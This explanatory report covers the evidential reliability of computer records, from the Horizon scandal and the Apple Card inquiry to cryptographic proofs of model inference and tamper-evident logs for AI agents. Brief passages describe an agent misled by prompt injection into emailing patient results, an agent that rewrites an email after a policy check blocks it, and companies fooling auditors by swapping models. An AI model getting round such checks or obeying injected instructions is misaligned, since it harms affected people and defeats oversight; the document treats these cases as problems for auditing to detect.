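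In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, partly because the Post Office had not disclosed what it knew about these problems. In many cases the prosecutors had not obtained the detailed transaction logs, which Fujitsu held. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

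From 1984, a party relying on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission thought this too burdensome and assumed that most computer errors are either obvious or due to bad input. Parliament repealed the rule in 1999, leaving a common-law presumption that a machine was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. This made cases based on computer records harder to defend, because the defendant has to produce some evidence of a fault and the fault records usually belong to the other side.

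The presumption also encourages a statistical mistake. Suppose that each year, out of every 1,000 branches, one has a shortfall because of theft and another shows one because of a software bug. The software is correct for 99.9% of branches, but it causes half of the shortfalls. Prosecutors only look at branches with shortfalls, so the system's overall reliability is weak evidence that a particular defendant is guilty. The same applies to a robot's log that people examine only after an accident.

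Between January and April 2025 the Ministry of Justice invited evidence on how to change the presumption for criminal cases. It is difficult to decide which evidence a new rule should cover. A message someone typed is different from a balance software calculated, and courts could not function if an expert had to vouch for every text message. The barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues have proposed that the party relying on a system should first disclose the system's known errors and security records, and should have to prove the system reliable only if these raise doubts.

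In the United States, the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. The rule would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, if a person giving the same opinion would have to qualify as an expert. The party would have to show that the output is based on sufficient data and on reliable methods that were applied reliably. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments.

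These rules would matter if a maker used its own log to clear itself. Suppose the patient in room 12 sues, and the delivery robot's log contains the entry "consent given". Under the English presumption, she would need some evidence that the speech recogniser was faulty. Under the proposed American Rule 707, if the entry counts as machine-generated opinion, the hospital would have to show that the recogniser was reliable, either through an expert or under the rule itself. But Rule 707 would only govern whether a court may admit a record, so it wouldn't have helped the *Benavides* family obtain the snapshot.

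## The Apple Card inquiry: clearing a credit model of discrimination

In 2019, customers accused the Apple Card of discriminating against women. Unlike the subpostmasters, who could not get the records that might have cleared them, the regulator that investigated obtained the lender's data on nearly 400,000 applicants. It largely cleared the system.

### The complaints

Apple launched its credit card in August 2019 with Goldman Sachs, which decided who got one and on what terms. In November David Heinemeier Hansson, a software developer, complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. According to Banking Dive, his credit score was lower than hers. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders then reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Within days Goldman reviewed both couples'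 files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

Heinemeier Hansson told Bloomberg, "It's not a gender-discrimination intent but it is a gender-discrimination outcome." American law calls the first kind disparate treatment, which means deliberately using a forbidden characteristic, such as sex or marital status, in a lending decision. The second kind is disparate impact, in which a policy that never mentions the characteristic still produces worse outcomes for a protected group without a legitimate business reason. A lender could be liable for disparate impact even if nobody there meant to discriminate, so an investigator could test for it without proving anyone's motives.

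### What the regulator examined

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) covers both kinds of discrimination. The department's staff read several thousand pages of records, met both companies and interviewed applicants who had complained. They found no policy of giving women lower credit limits and no other sign that Goldman had deliberately judged women by a different standard.

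To test for disparate impact, the department's analysts ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch until the first complaints. A regression is a statistical method that can estimate how much difference an applicant's sex makes after controlling for other differences between applicants. The analysts concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

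The department also asked Goldman to explain its decision about each person who had complained to the department. Goldman could always identify the factors behind the decision, such as credit score, debt, income or missed payments, and the decisions appeared consistent with its credit policy. Lenders look at each person's own credit history, although many complainants believed that couples who share their finances are entitled to the same terms. Spouses' histories often differed. In some couples only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one.

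The department was more critical of the customer service. The law required Goldman to give reasons for refusing credit but not for setting a low limit, so customers with low limits had little idea why they had been given them. They also had to wait six months to appeal, until Goldman dropped this rule after the complaints. The department thought that Goldman had been unprepared for the surprising results its model might produce, and that pressure to launch by a set date had made matters worse.

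### Why the department could test the rule

Federal law has banned sex discrimination in lending since the 1970s, so Goldman could not choose its own definition of discrimination after the complaints. A rule against discrimination is a hyperproperty, which concerns many decisions together, so the department would have learned little from the two couples' files alone. But Goldman had stored its decisions and the information behind them. Because the department supervises Goldman's New York bank and regularly examines such banks for discrimination, Goldman could not realistically have refused to share these records. According to the published report, which mentions no subpoena, Goldman and Apple provided the data.

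With so many applicants, chance has little effect on the measured difference between men's and women's approval rates. If half the applicants were women and Goldman approved 70% of each sex, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 0.3 percentage points.

The published report also doesn't say whether the data included every application, or how anyone checked. One possible check was to compare the number of applications with the number of credit reports that Goldman had obtained from TransUnion, a credit bureau. The report doesn't explain how the analysts knew applicants' sex either. US lenders generally can't ask credit card applicants for it, so analysts often infer it from first names. Occasional wrong guesses would shrink the measured gap only slightly. With equal numbers of men and women and 5% of each misclassified, a true gap of ten points would appear as nine.

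Heinemeier Hansson's case was probably not in the data, because he lived in a community-property state, where the law treats most of what a couple acquires during marriage as jointly owned, and New York isn't one. The report's most important omission is that it doesn't list the controls in the regression or give the results by sex.

### How the choice of controls decides the verdict

A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women. It approves 90% of applicants with long credit records and 40% of those with short ones, regardless of sex.

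| Credit record | Men who applied | Men approved | Women who applied | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 700 | 630 (90%) | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| Short | 300 | 120 (40%) | 600 | 240 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 750 (75%) | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |

Overall, the lender approves 75% of men and 60% of women. An investigator who compares people with equally long records finds no gap, because the difference comes entirely from women having shorter records.

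Now suppose that all 2,000 applicants have the same income and have never missed a payment. A second investigator decides that income and missed payments are the fair basis for comparison and leaves out the length of the record, so she compares all the men with all the women and finds a gap of 15 points. Both investigators have done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about whether a short record is a good enough reason to refuse someone. The answer depends partly on how well the length of the record predicts default and partly on whether the lender could predict default as well in another way.

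Adding controls does not always make the comparison fairer. If the lender decides each application solely on its model's score, an investigator who controls for that score will never find a gap, however biased the score is. But with too few controls, a lender may seem to discriminate when it is only responding to real differences in risk. Without the list of controls, an outsider can't tell how demanding the department's test was.

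### Measures of fairness that conflict

The lender in the table treats people with the same record alike, but it fails another common test, demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates for men and women. It could pass by approving 65% of women with short records, which would raise women's overall rate to 75%, the same as men's. But it would still approve only 40% of men with short records, and deciding by sex would be disparate treatment. The lender can satisfy both tests with these applicants only by approving people with long and short records at the same rate, which means ignoring the record.

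A third measure, equalized odds, requires the lender to have the same error rates for both groups, both in rejecting good borrowers and in accepting bad ones. Say that 90% of applicants with long records would repay and 60% of those with short records would, and that the lender can't tell which applicants in each category would repay. It then approves 79% of the men who would have repaid but only 65% of the women. A real investigator would have trouble calculating these figures, because the lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

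Unless the schema names the measure in advance, a lender and its critics can each choose one that supports their case.

### Lawful decisions from biased records

Controlling for credit history assumes that the history is neutral. The women in the table might have shorter records because banks had put mortgages in their husbands' names. Record length would then be a proxy, a neutral-looking measure that partly reflects sex, and the first investigator's comparison would hide the effect of sex on credit decisions.

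The department accepts that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate inequality in this way. It gives the example of payday lenders, which typically report unpaid loans to credit bureaus but not repaid ones, so these loans can lower a customer's score but not raise it. Lenders also test new models on past lending data, which may reflect earlier discrimination. One possible remedy is to use other information to assess people with little credit history. Goldman tried this for a few months by letting some of them share their record of buying Apple devices, but stopped after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

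The department's finding was about compliance with the law at the time. The department also said that unequal access to credit was a systemic problem, that its finding did not disprove this, and that both credit scoring and anti-discrimination laws needed strengthening.

### Explanations that look fair

Goldman's explanations of individual decisions are weaker evidence than the regression. When a model uses many factors, there is usually a lawful one that counts against an applicant, which the lender can cite. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) uses its title for the general problem of promoting the false impression that a model respects certain ethical values. It shows that a simple set of rules can match most of an unfair model's decisions but look considerably fairer than the model. If the rules match 95% of decisions, much of the unfairness may lie in the other 5%.

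A company could also change the model after an audit. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) considers a company that shows an auditor one model and then deploys another that agrees with it only on the cases the auditor checked. The paper calculates how much unfairness remains possible even if the auditor chooses the best cases to check. By its formula, the lender in the table could still widen its gap from 15 points to 70 after an auditor checked any 300 of its 2,000 decisions. To rule out any increase, the auditor would have to check all 850 decisions that rejected a man or approved a woman. These figures assume the worst case, in which the company can change any unchecked decision. In the paper's experiments with real types of model, companies could manipulate the result less, but larger audits still did not make manipulation impossible.

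*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors can scrutinise a system far more thoroughly if they can inspect its inner workings, data and documentation than if they can only send it questions. The New York analysts examined decisions Goldman had already made, so a later change of model could not have affected their result. To mislead them, Goldman would have had to falsify or withhold records, and customers could have checked any false entries against the terms they had received. A lender that refuses to reveal its model may still be able to prove some facts about it cryptographically.

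### A lender that had not tested its models

In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied breaking the law, and because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement with Earnest, alleges that the company never tested its models for disparate impact. Until September 2017, its model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which people from an applicant's college default on their loans. An applicant could therefore score worse because of other people's defaults. The state alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The document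 gives no figures for the difference and describes no statistical controls, so outsiders can't check this allegation any better than New York's finding.

According to the more specific allegations about record-keeping, Earnest's staff could override the model on both approvals and interest rates until 2018, and had no established practice for recording these decisions. For example, an applicant with a job at a top law firm could get a discount that the model's score did not justify. Earnest later built another model, at least partly to replicate decisions from the refinancing business, so any bias in those decisions could have carried over.

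When Earnest's staff rejected applicants, they chose the reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out real reasons, including the Cohort Default Rate, so staff picked something else. At other times the software failed to generate a specific reason, and an employee had to work out why the model had rejected an applicant without being able to see how it had produced that result. An investigator who trusted the stored reasons would have concluded that education played no part in some decisions where it had lowered the applicant's score.

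Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models for discrimination every year. It must keep each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how staff used the prediction, the decision, the price and any later defaults. It must also record each model's parameters and the dates it was in use, and keep documentation of its lending decisions for four years. With these records, an investigator could compare the model's recommendation with the final decision, so bias in staff overrides would no longer be mixed in with the model's results.

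### When the law changes

The federal credit rules no longer include the test that the New York analysts applied. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it in April 2026, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, and declared that the federal law on equal credit does not recognise disparate impact. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* quotes the new commentary, which prohibits neutral criteria only if they are proxies that someone designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic.

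A regression showing worse outcomes for women could therefore no longer prove a violation of the federal rule by itself. An investigator would also need evidence of intent, such as emails or design documents, which the lender may never have written or may have deleted.

The change took effect on 21 July 2026. Written arguments in the first lawsuit against it will continue until January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. Two more organisations sued in October, according to Rouzer's (2026) announcement for the plaintiffs, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

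Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that state laws against disparate impact still apply. A lender that used the Cohort Default Rate today without meaning to discriminate could comply with the federal rule and still break one of these state laws.

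## Proving that a procedure was followed without disclosing it

New York's regulator could examine Goldman's lending records, but the public had to take its conclusions on trust, because the model and the applicants' data stayed private. With cryptography, an organisation can prove to anyone that it applied a fixed rule to fixed data while keeping both secret. Kroll, Huey and colleagues explain in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) how this could work for the US diversity visa lottery.

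### The visa lottery

Each year the State Department runs a lottery for 50,000 permanent resident visas for people from countries that send relatively few immigrants to the United States. It groups the applicants by region, puts each group in random order and takes winners from the top of each list. Winners who pass an eligibility check receive a visa.

Applicants have some reason for doubt. Programming errors and lax management led the department to announce incorrect results in the 2012 lottery. Some applicants also suspect that the US government favours certain people. That suspicion can endanger winners, since others may treat a win as evidence of secret work for the Americans.

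Publishing the program wouldn't prove that officials had followed the procedure. It appears to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would produce different winners. Nobody could tell whether officials had run it once or had run it repeatedly and kept the list they liked. Publishing the applications would violate the privacy of people who don't want anyone to know they applied.

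Kroll and colleagues want the department to be able to prove that it used the same rule for every applicant, that it fixed the rule before it knew who the applicants were, that the rule and the inputs reproduce each decision, and that no interested party controlled the random numbers. They call this procedural regularity.

### Sealing a number in advance

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Suppose the department chooses the secret number 37. It joins 37 to a long random number, called the opening key, and runs both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. It publishes only the fingerprint. When it later reveals 37 and the key, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

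The department can't switch to another number, because nobody knows a practical way to find a different number and key with the same fingerprint. The key prevents outsiders from working out the 37 from the fingerprint. If the fingerprint were computed from the number alone, anyone could compute the fingerprints of 1, 2, 3 and so on until one matched. The department can commit to a whole program in the same way.

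A commitment doesn't guarantee that the sealed file contains anything sensible. The department could publish a commitment that it can't open, or refuse to open one with embarrassing contents. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish this and assume the worst about the missing file, as American courts may do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

### Proving knowledge of a secret

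A zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden value has a certain property while the value stays hidden. A small example uses only remainders after division by 23. Paula's secret is 6, and she has published the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8. Anyone could find the 6 by trial here, but nobody knows a practical way to do so when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. She convinces Victor that she knows the secret as follows:

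1. Paula picks a new random number from 0 to 21, say 3, and sends Victor the remainder of 5³, which is 10.
2. Victor tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, Paula reveals the 3, and Victor checks that 5³ leaves 10. If it lands tails, she reveals the sum of her secret and the random number, which is 9 (she would subtract 22 from any sum above 21). Victor checks that 5⁹ leaves the same remainder as 10 × 8. Both leave 11.

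An impostor can prepare for heads or tails, but not both, because the difference between the two answers is the secret. She therefore has a one-in-two chance of being caught in each round, and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 20 rounds. Victor learns nothing about the secret, because in each round he sees only the random number or the sum, and either one looks random by itself.

To prove that a whole program ran correctly, cryptographers turn its steps into equations between hidden numbers and prove that all the equations hold. A hash function usually replaces the coin, so the proof becomes a file that anyone can check later. If the department commits to its rule, the inputs and the outcome, it can prove that this rule produces this outcome from these inputs.

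### A lottery with five entrants

Suppose five people compete for two visas:

1. Before applications open, the department publishes commitments to its program and to the secret number 37.
2. It gives each applicant an entry number, commits to the full list, and hands out receipts that tie each number to that list.
3. At a public ceremony, somebody draws the number 27. The seed, which determines the whole draw, is 37 + 27 = 64.
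4. The program multiplies each entry number by 64 and takes the remainder after division by 101. The two lowest remainders win.
5. The department opens its commitment to 37, announces that the cut-off is 61, and publishes a zero-knowledge proof of the result.

| Entry number | Remainder with secret 37 | Remainder with secret 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 61 (wins) | 73 |
| 29 | 38 (wins) | 67 |
| 44 | 89 | 32 (wins) |
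| 63 | 93 | 55 |
| 80 | 70 | 49 (wins) |

The applicant with number 80 can multiply it by 64, get a remainder of 70 and see that she lost. She can't check the cut-off because she doesn't know the other entries, so the proof shows that exactly two entries on the committed list have a remainder of 61 or less.

The commitment prevents the department from changing its secret after the ceremony. Changing it from 37 to 38 would give both visas to different people. Without the public number, the department would know the seed while handing out entry numbers and could give its friends winning ones. The secret number is also needed, because otherwise anyone who rigged the ceremony could choose the winners. Kroll and colleagues mention a real case of rigging, in which an employee of an American lottery association installed software on the computer that ran the draw and used it to buy winning tickets.

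The department could still enter invented people. If it added five of them before the ceremony, they would win one of the two visas on average, and the proof would still be valid because it doesn't establish that the people on the list exist. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder to rule out and point to methods from secure electronic voting. If the department dislikes the result, it might also claim to have lost its key and ask for a new draw, so the rules should specify in advance what happens in that case.

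### Why the design has to come first

The department can't add any of this after a disputed draw. If it never recorded a seed, nobody can reproduce the result, even by reading the program. Kroll and colleagues therefore argue that accountability must be part of a system's design, and that their methods "cannot salvage a poorly designed system after the fact". They still want courts and regulators to review decisions afterwards, and designing for accountability ensures that these reviewers have evidence to check.

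In the United States, authorities certified particular versions of voting machine software, but in many places officials used updated versions that nobody had certified. If the certifiers had published a commitment to the approved version, and each machine had to prove that it ran that version, the substitution would have been detected.

The same tools can test whether decisions comply with some rules about their content. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a lender whose program recalculates each credit score with the applicant's sex reversed. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the two scores always match, without revealing the model. But it couldn't rule out bias through a proxy such as a short credit record. The rule must also be precise enough for a program to check, and discrimination law often isn't.

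### Which model gave the answer?

In a machine-learning system, the committed rule is mostly a set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. An investigator may need to know whether the model named in a log produced the logged output, because companies sometimes run something other than the model they advertise. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites research by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that were statistically incompatible with the original weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that proof of which model ran could also show that the model in service is the one outside evaluators tested.

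An investigator can run the model again on the logged input, ask for a zero-knowledge proof of the computation, or rely on a statement signed by the chip that ran the model.

### Running the model again

Rerunning the model is the simplest method and takes about as much computation as the original run. It requires the model's weights, so either the company does it and others have to trust the result, or an outside expert gets access to the weights. If an AI agent used tools, whoever reruns it has to supply the tool results from the log, because the websites and files may have changed since.

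Language models often choose each token (a word or part of one) at random, according to calculated probabilities. As in the lottery, a recorded seed makes these choices repeatable. An operator can also remove this random choice by always taking the most probable token, but the same prompt can still produce different replies.

Part of the cause is floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, illustrates this. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The differences are normally tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, one can change which token the model picks, and every later token depends on that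 choice.

In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, that varying batch sizes are the main cause of the changes in order, rather than the unpredictable timing of parallel calculations, which many engineers had blamed. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with the load and affects how the chip divides up long sums. A reply can therefore depend on how busy the server was, which an investigator can't recreate from the prompt and settings alone.

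Thinking Machines released replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post by Morph, which sells code-editing models, reports that 1,000 identical runs gave 80 different outputs with ordinary routines but all matched with the new ones. It reports an overhead of about 34%.

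This work made exact replay practical, but only for operators who switch it on before the incident. They also need to log the seed, settings, exact weights, software version and, ideally, the chip type.

An investigator who can't reproduce a reply exactly can still look for an approximate match. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) treats each honest run as a random draw from a range of slightly different probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) also develops a check that tolerates numerical noise. A token that the model would almost never have chosen is strong evidence that someone changed the reply or the model. But a forger who replaced a token with an almost equally probable one could escape notice, even if the change altered the meaning.

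### Proving the computation

With a zero-knowledge proof, the checker doesn't need the weights. The company commits to them once and then proves that the committed model produced a given reply from the stated input. The checker has to trust the cryptography and the software that checks the proof, and has to know that the commitment belongs to the right model.

Computing time was long the main obstacle. *DiFR* cites a 2025 system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, or about a month for a 1,000-token reply. Provers have since become much faster. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports results for a miniature language model on a laptop, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a prover from 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve.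 Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its main figures. Solberg (2026) described a rival system in *Sable* the same month.

| Prover | Model and parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt Atlas | nanoGPT, 250,000 | 14 s | 0.5 s | *Jolt Atlas* |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion | 388 s | 2.4 s | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
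| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 19 s | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (about 17 billion used per token) | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, averaged over batches | 17 s | Help Net Security |

The provers ran on hardware ranging from a laptop to a data-centre chip, so the table is not a ranking. The improvement is clearer when provers are compared on the same model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model. That is more than 5,000 times as long as FlashProve takes.

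Producing a proof still takes much more computing time than running the model. FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as an ordinary server, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own engine needs to compute the same tokens. Solberg puts the price of a proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, which is a lot to pay for every chatbot reply but trivial for one reply in a lawsuit.

A proof may be pointless if the checker already has the model's weights. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) reports that a proof for one block of a model took 41 seconds to produce and 0.18 seconds to check, while recalculating the block took 0.09 seconds.

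### The model that gets proved

These provers require whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a rounded version of the model, which behaves slightly differently. Solberg found that the rounded Qwen2.5 would choose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a test text. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, its score fell from 83.2% to 81.8%.

A company therefore can't run its ordinary model and wait until something goes wrong to ask for a proof. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the rounded Llama model, and none matched its first choice at every token. If the two versions disagree on 7% of tokens and the disagreements are independent, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens will match throughout.

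A company that wants to be able to prove that a reply came from its model has to serve the rounded model from the start, as Kroll and colleagues' argument about design would suggest. If it logged the inputs and seeds, it could produce proofs later, and only for the replies that somebody disputes.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the rounding by proving a model's computations as companies ordinarily run them. The prototype took 450 seconds of chip time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the argument that the method reveals nothing secret is unfinished.

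Proofs also differ in what they cover. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the most probable next token after a given text. An option to check the whole reply accepts tokens that weren't the most probable. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random choices, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as a complete, shorter reply. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and where the reply ends. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

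The software can also be wrong. Anthropic's collaborators verified FlashProve's protocol with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But Help Net Security reports the team doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all agree.

### Trusting the chip

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. In a process called attestation, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software in that area, which can include the model's weights, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A checker verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved model. If the sealed program also signs each input and reply, an investigator can link them to the model.

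Attestation takes far less computation than a proof because the model uses its ordinary arithmetic and runs at close to its ordinary speed. It is also useful outside investigations. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect the company's model weights and its users' data.

In exchange, the checker has to trust the manufacturer, the design of the chip and the sealed software. The operator usually keeps the machine in its own building, and researchers have extracted signing keys from some chips of this kind. If the patient in room 12 sued the hospital, she would have to rely on a chip in the hospital's possession. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, but the hospital might first have to switch to a model whose computations it can prove.

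### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose the hospital can prove that the committed speech recogniser turned the sound clip from room 12 into "come in", that the committed rule allows the robot to enter after those words, and that the program applied the rule. These proofs would exclude a swapped model, an edited result and a rule the hospital wrote afterwards, which would settle several of the usual disputes about a log.

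Like the robot's log, the proofs don't show who said the words. Every step of the calculation would be correct even if the words came from the television. A microphone that signs its recordings would show that the hospital hadn't replaced the clip, but not whose voice is on it.

Such proofs also can't show that the rule was good. For example, compliance with a rule that accepts "come in" from any voice is easy to prove, but the rule is a poor test of consent.

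A proof also doesn't cover what happens outside the proved computation. It may cover an agent's written command to delete a file, for example, but not what the file system did with the command. A second program might edit the model's reply before anyone sees it. A company could run a prompt a hundred times and prove only the reply it likes best, just as officials could rerun the lottery. Sable counters this by deriving the seed from a number the user supplies, but the company could still reword its own hidden instructions and try again unless it had committed to them too.

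Finally, the company chooses which runs to prove, and valid proofs of the logged runs can't reveal one that it never logged.

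## Tamper-evident logs for AI agents

An AI agent can make thousands of tool calls in a few hours, and when it does harm, the cause is often a sequence of steps rather than a single wrong reply. Cryptographic proof that a certain model wrote a certain reply therefore settles only a small part of the dispute. To reconstruct what happened, an investigator needs a log of the whole run and some assurance that neither the operator nor an intruder nor the agent itself changed it afterwards.

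### What the log has to contain

Suppose the hospital also uses an AI agent for its correspondence. A nurse types "Send Ms Ward's test results to her doctor" and the agent replies "Done". The next day Ms Ward's employer rings to say it has received them. As in ISACA's example of the office assistant, the request and the reply alone don't show what went wrong. The agent may have picked the wrong address from her file, the file may have been out of date, or another agent may have supplied the address. A document the agent read may also have contained a hidden instruction to send the results there, an attack known as prompt injection. An investigator needs several kinds of log entry to tell these explanations apart.

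| What the log holds | In this case | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software version | The version in use that afternoon | Whether later tests use the same agent |
| Instructions | The nurse's request and the hospital's standing instructions | Whether anyone told the agent to check addresses |
| Permissions in force | Permission to email outside addresses, and the version of the policy | Whether the agent exceeded its authority or had too much of it |
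| Retrieved material | Ms Ward's file, with a hash of its contents | Whether the wrong address was already in the file |
| Tool calls and results | The email's full text and address, and the mail server's response | What left the hospital and where it went |
| Approvals | Who approved the email, when, and what they saw on the screen | Whether the approver could have noticed the mistake |
| Hand-overs | The request from one agent to another, and the authority that came with it | Which agent introduced the error |

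*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a similar list of eight fields for each action. It records the agent's proposed action separately from what the software ran, because the two can differ. It deliberately omits the model's written reasoning, because the form of that reasoning varies between models, it can contain private information, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. The omission matters little when checking a rule about permissions, but it removes possible evidence of whether the agent followed a rule about motives, such as the delivery robot's rule against deception.

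Failed attempts belong in the log too. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customer records and tries to send an email, which a policy check blocks. The agent rewrites the email, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the steps that succeeded, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did a routine job or found a way round the rule. Nian and colleagues report that current tools rarely record retries, approvals and hand-overs as separate phases.

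They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that is absent from every relevant entry, the log can't show whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. Suppose the hospital forbids emails to outside addresses without a nurse's approval. If the log has no field for approvals, it can't show whether the agent followed that rule. The hospital therefore has to write its rules first and design the log to fit them.

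### Linking the entries

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own contents and the hash of the entry before:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(0) is a fixed starting value. In a toy version small enough to check by hand, h(0) is 0 and a number stands for each entry's contents. H multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the entry's number and takes the remainder after division by 97.

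| Entry | Number | Hash | Hash after someone changes entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nurse asks the agent to send the results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Policy check refuses, address unverified | 45 | 68 | 75 |
| 3. Agent tries again | 30 | 31 | 4 |
| 4. Mail server accepts the email | 71 | 90 | 14 |

The second hash, for instance, is the remainder when 12 × 10 + 45 = 165 is divided by 97, which is 68. Suppose someone at the hospital changes "refuses" to "allows" in entry 2, which changes the entry's number from 45 to 52. Anyone who recomputes the chain from the beginning then gets 75 instead of the stored 68, and the hashes of entries 3 and 4 no longer match either.

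The toy function is easy to cheat, because an entry with the number 142 would also give 68. A real hash function such as SHA-256 doesn't have this weakness.

The software also has to turn the same entry into the same bytes every time. JSON, a common log format, allows several ways of writing the same number and doesn't fix the order of the fields, so an entry nobody tampered with could fail the check just because a program saved it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a stricter format for this reason.

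### Ways round a plain chain

The person who changed entry 2 could also replace the stored hashes with 75, 4 and 14, which would make the forged log consistent. Deleting entry 4 is even easier, since the first three entries still form a valid chain, and the log would then contain no sign that the email went out.

One defence is to use a secret key that keeps changing. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee worked on this in the 1990s to achieve a property called forward integrity, which Bellare and Yee (2001) applied to keeping access logs secure despite break-ins. In a simple version, the logging program uses its current key to compute a tag for each entry, which nobody can forge without that key. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in after entry 1,000 finds only the latest key. They can forge later entries, but they can't reverse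 the hash function to recover the earlier keys, so they can't alter the first 1,000 entries without detection. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that needs little computation and also prevents the intruder from reading those entries.

Forward integrity protects the hospital's log from an intruder but gives Ms Ward much less protection from the hospital. Whoever checks the tags needs the first key, and anyone who has it can compute all the others. If the hospital kept a copy, it could rewrite the whole log.

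The hospital can address this by regularly depositing its latest hash with an outside party. If that party holds the 90, it will notice a rewritten log that ends in 14 or a shortened one that ends in 31, without needing to see the entries. The hospital can still change whatever it has logged since the last deposit, so more frequent deposits leave less of the log open to change. The hospital also has to announce in advance which deposits are its own. Otherwise it could deposit hashes from two different versions of the log and later produce whichever suited it.

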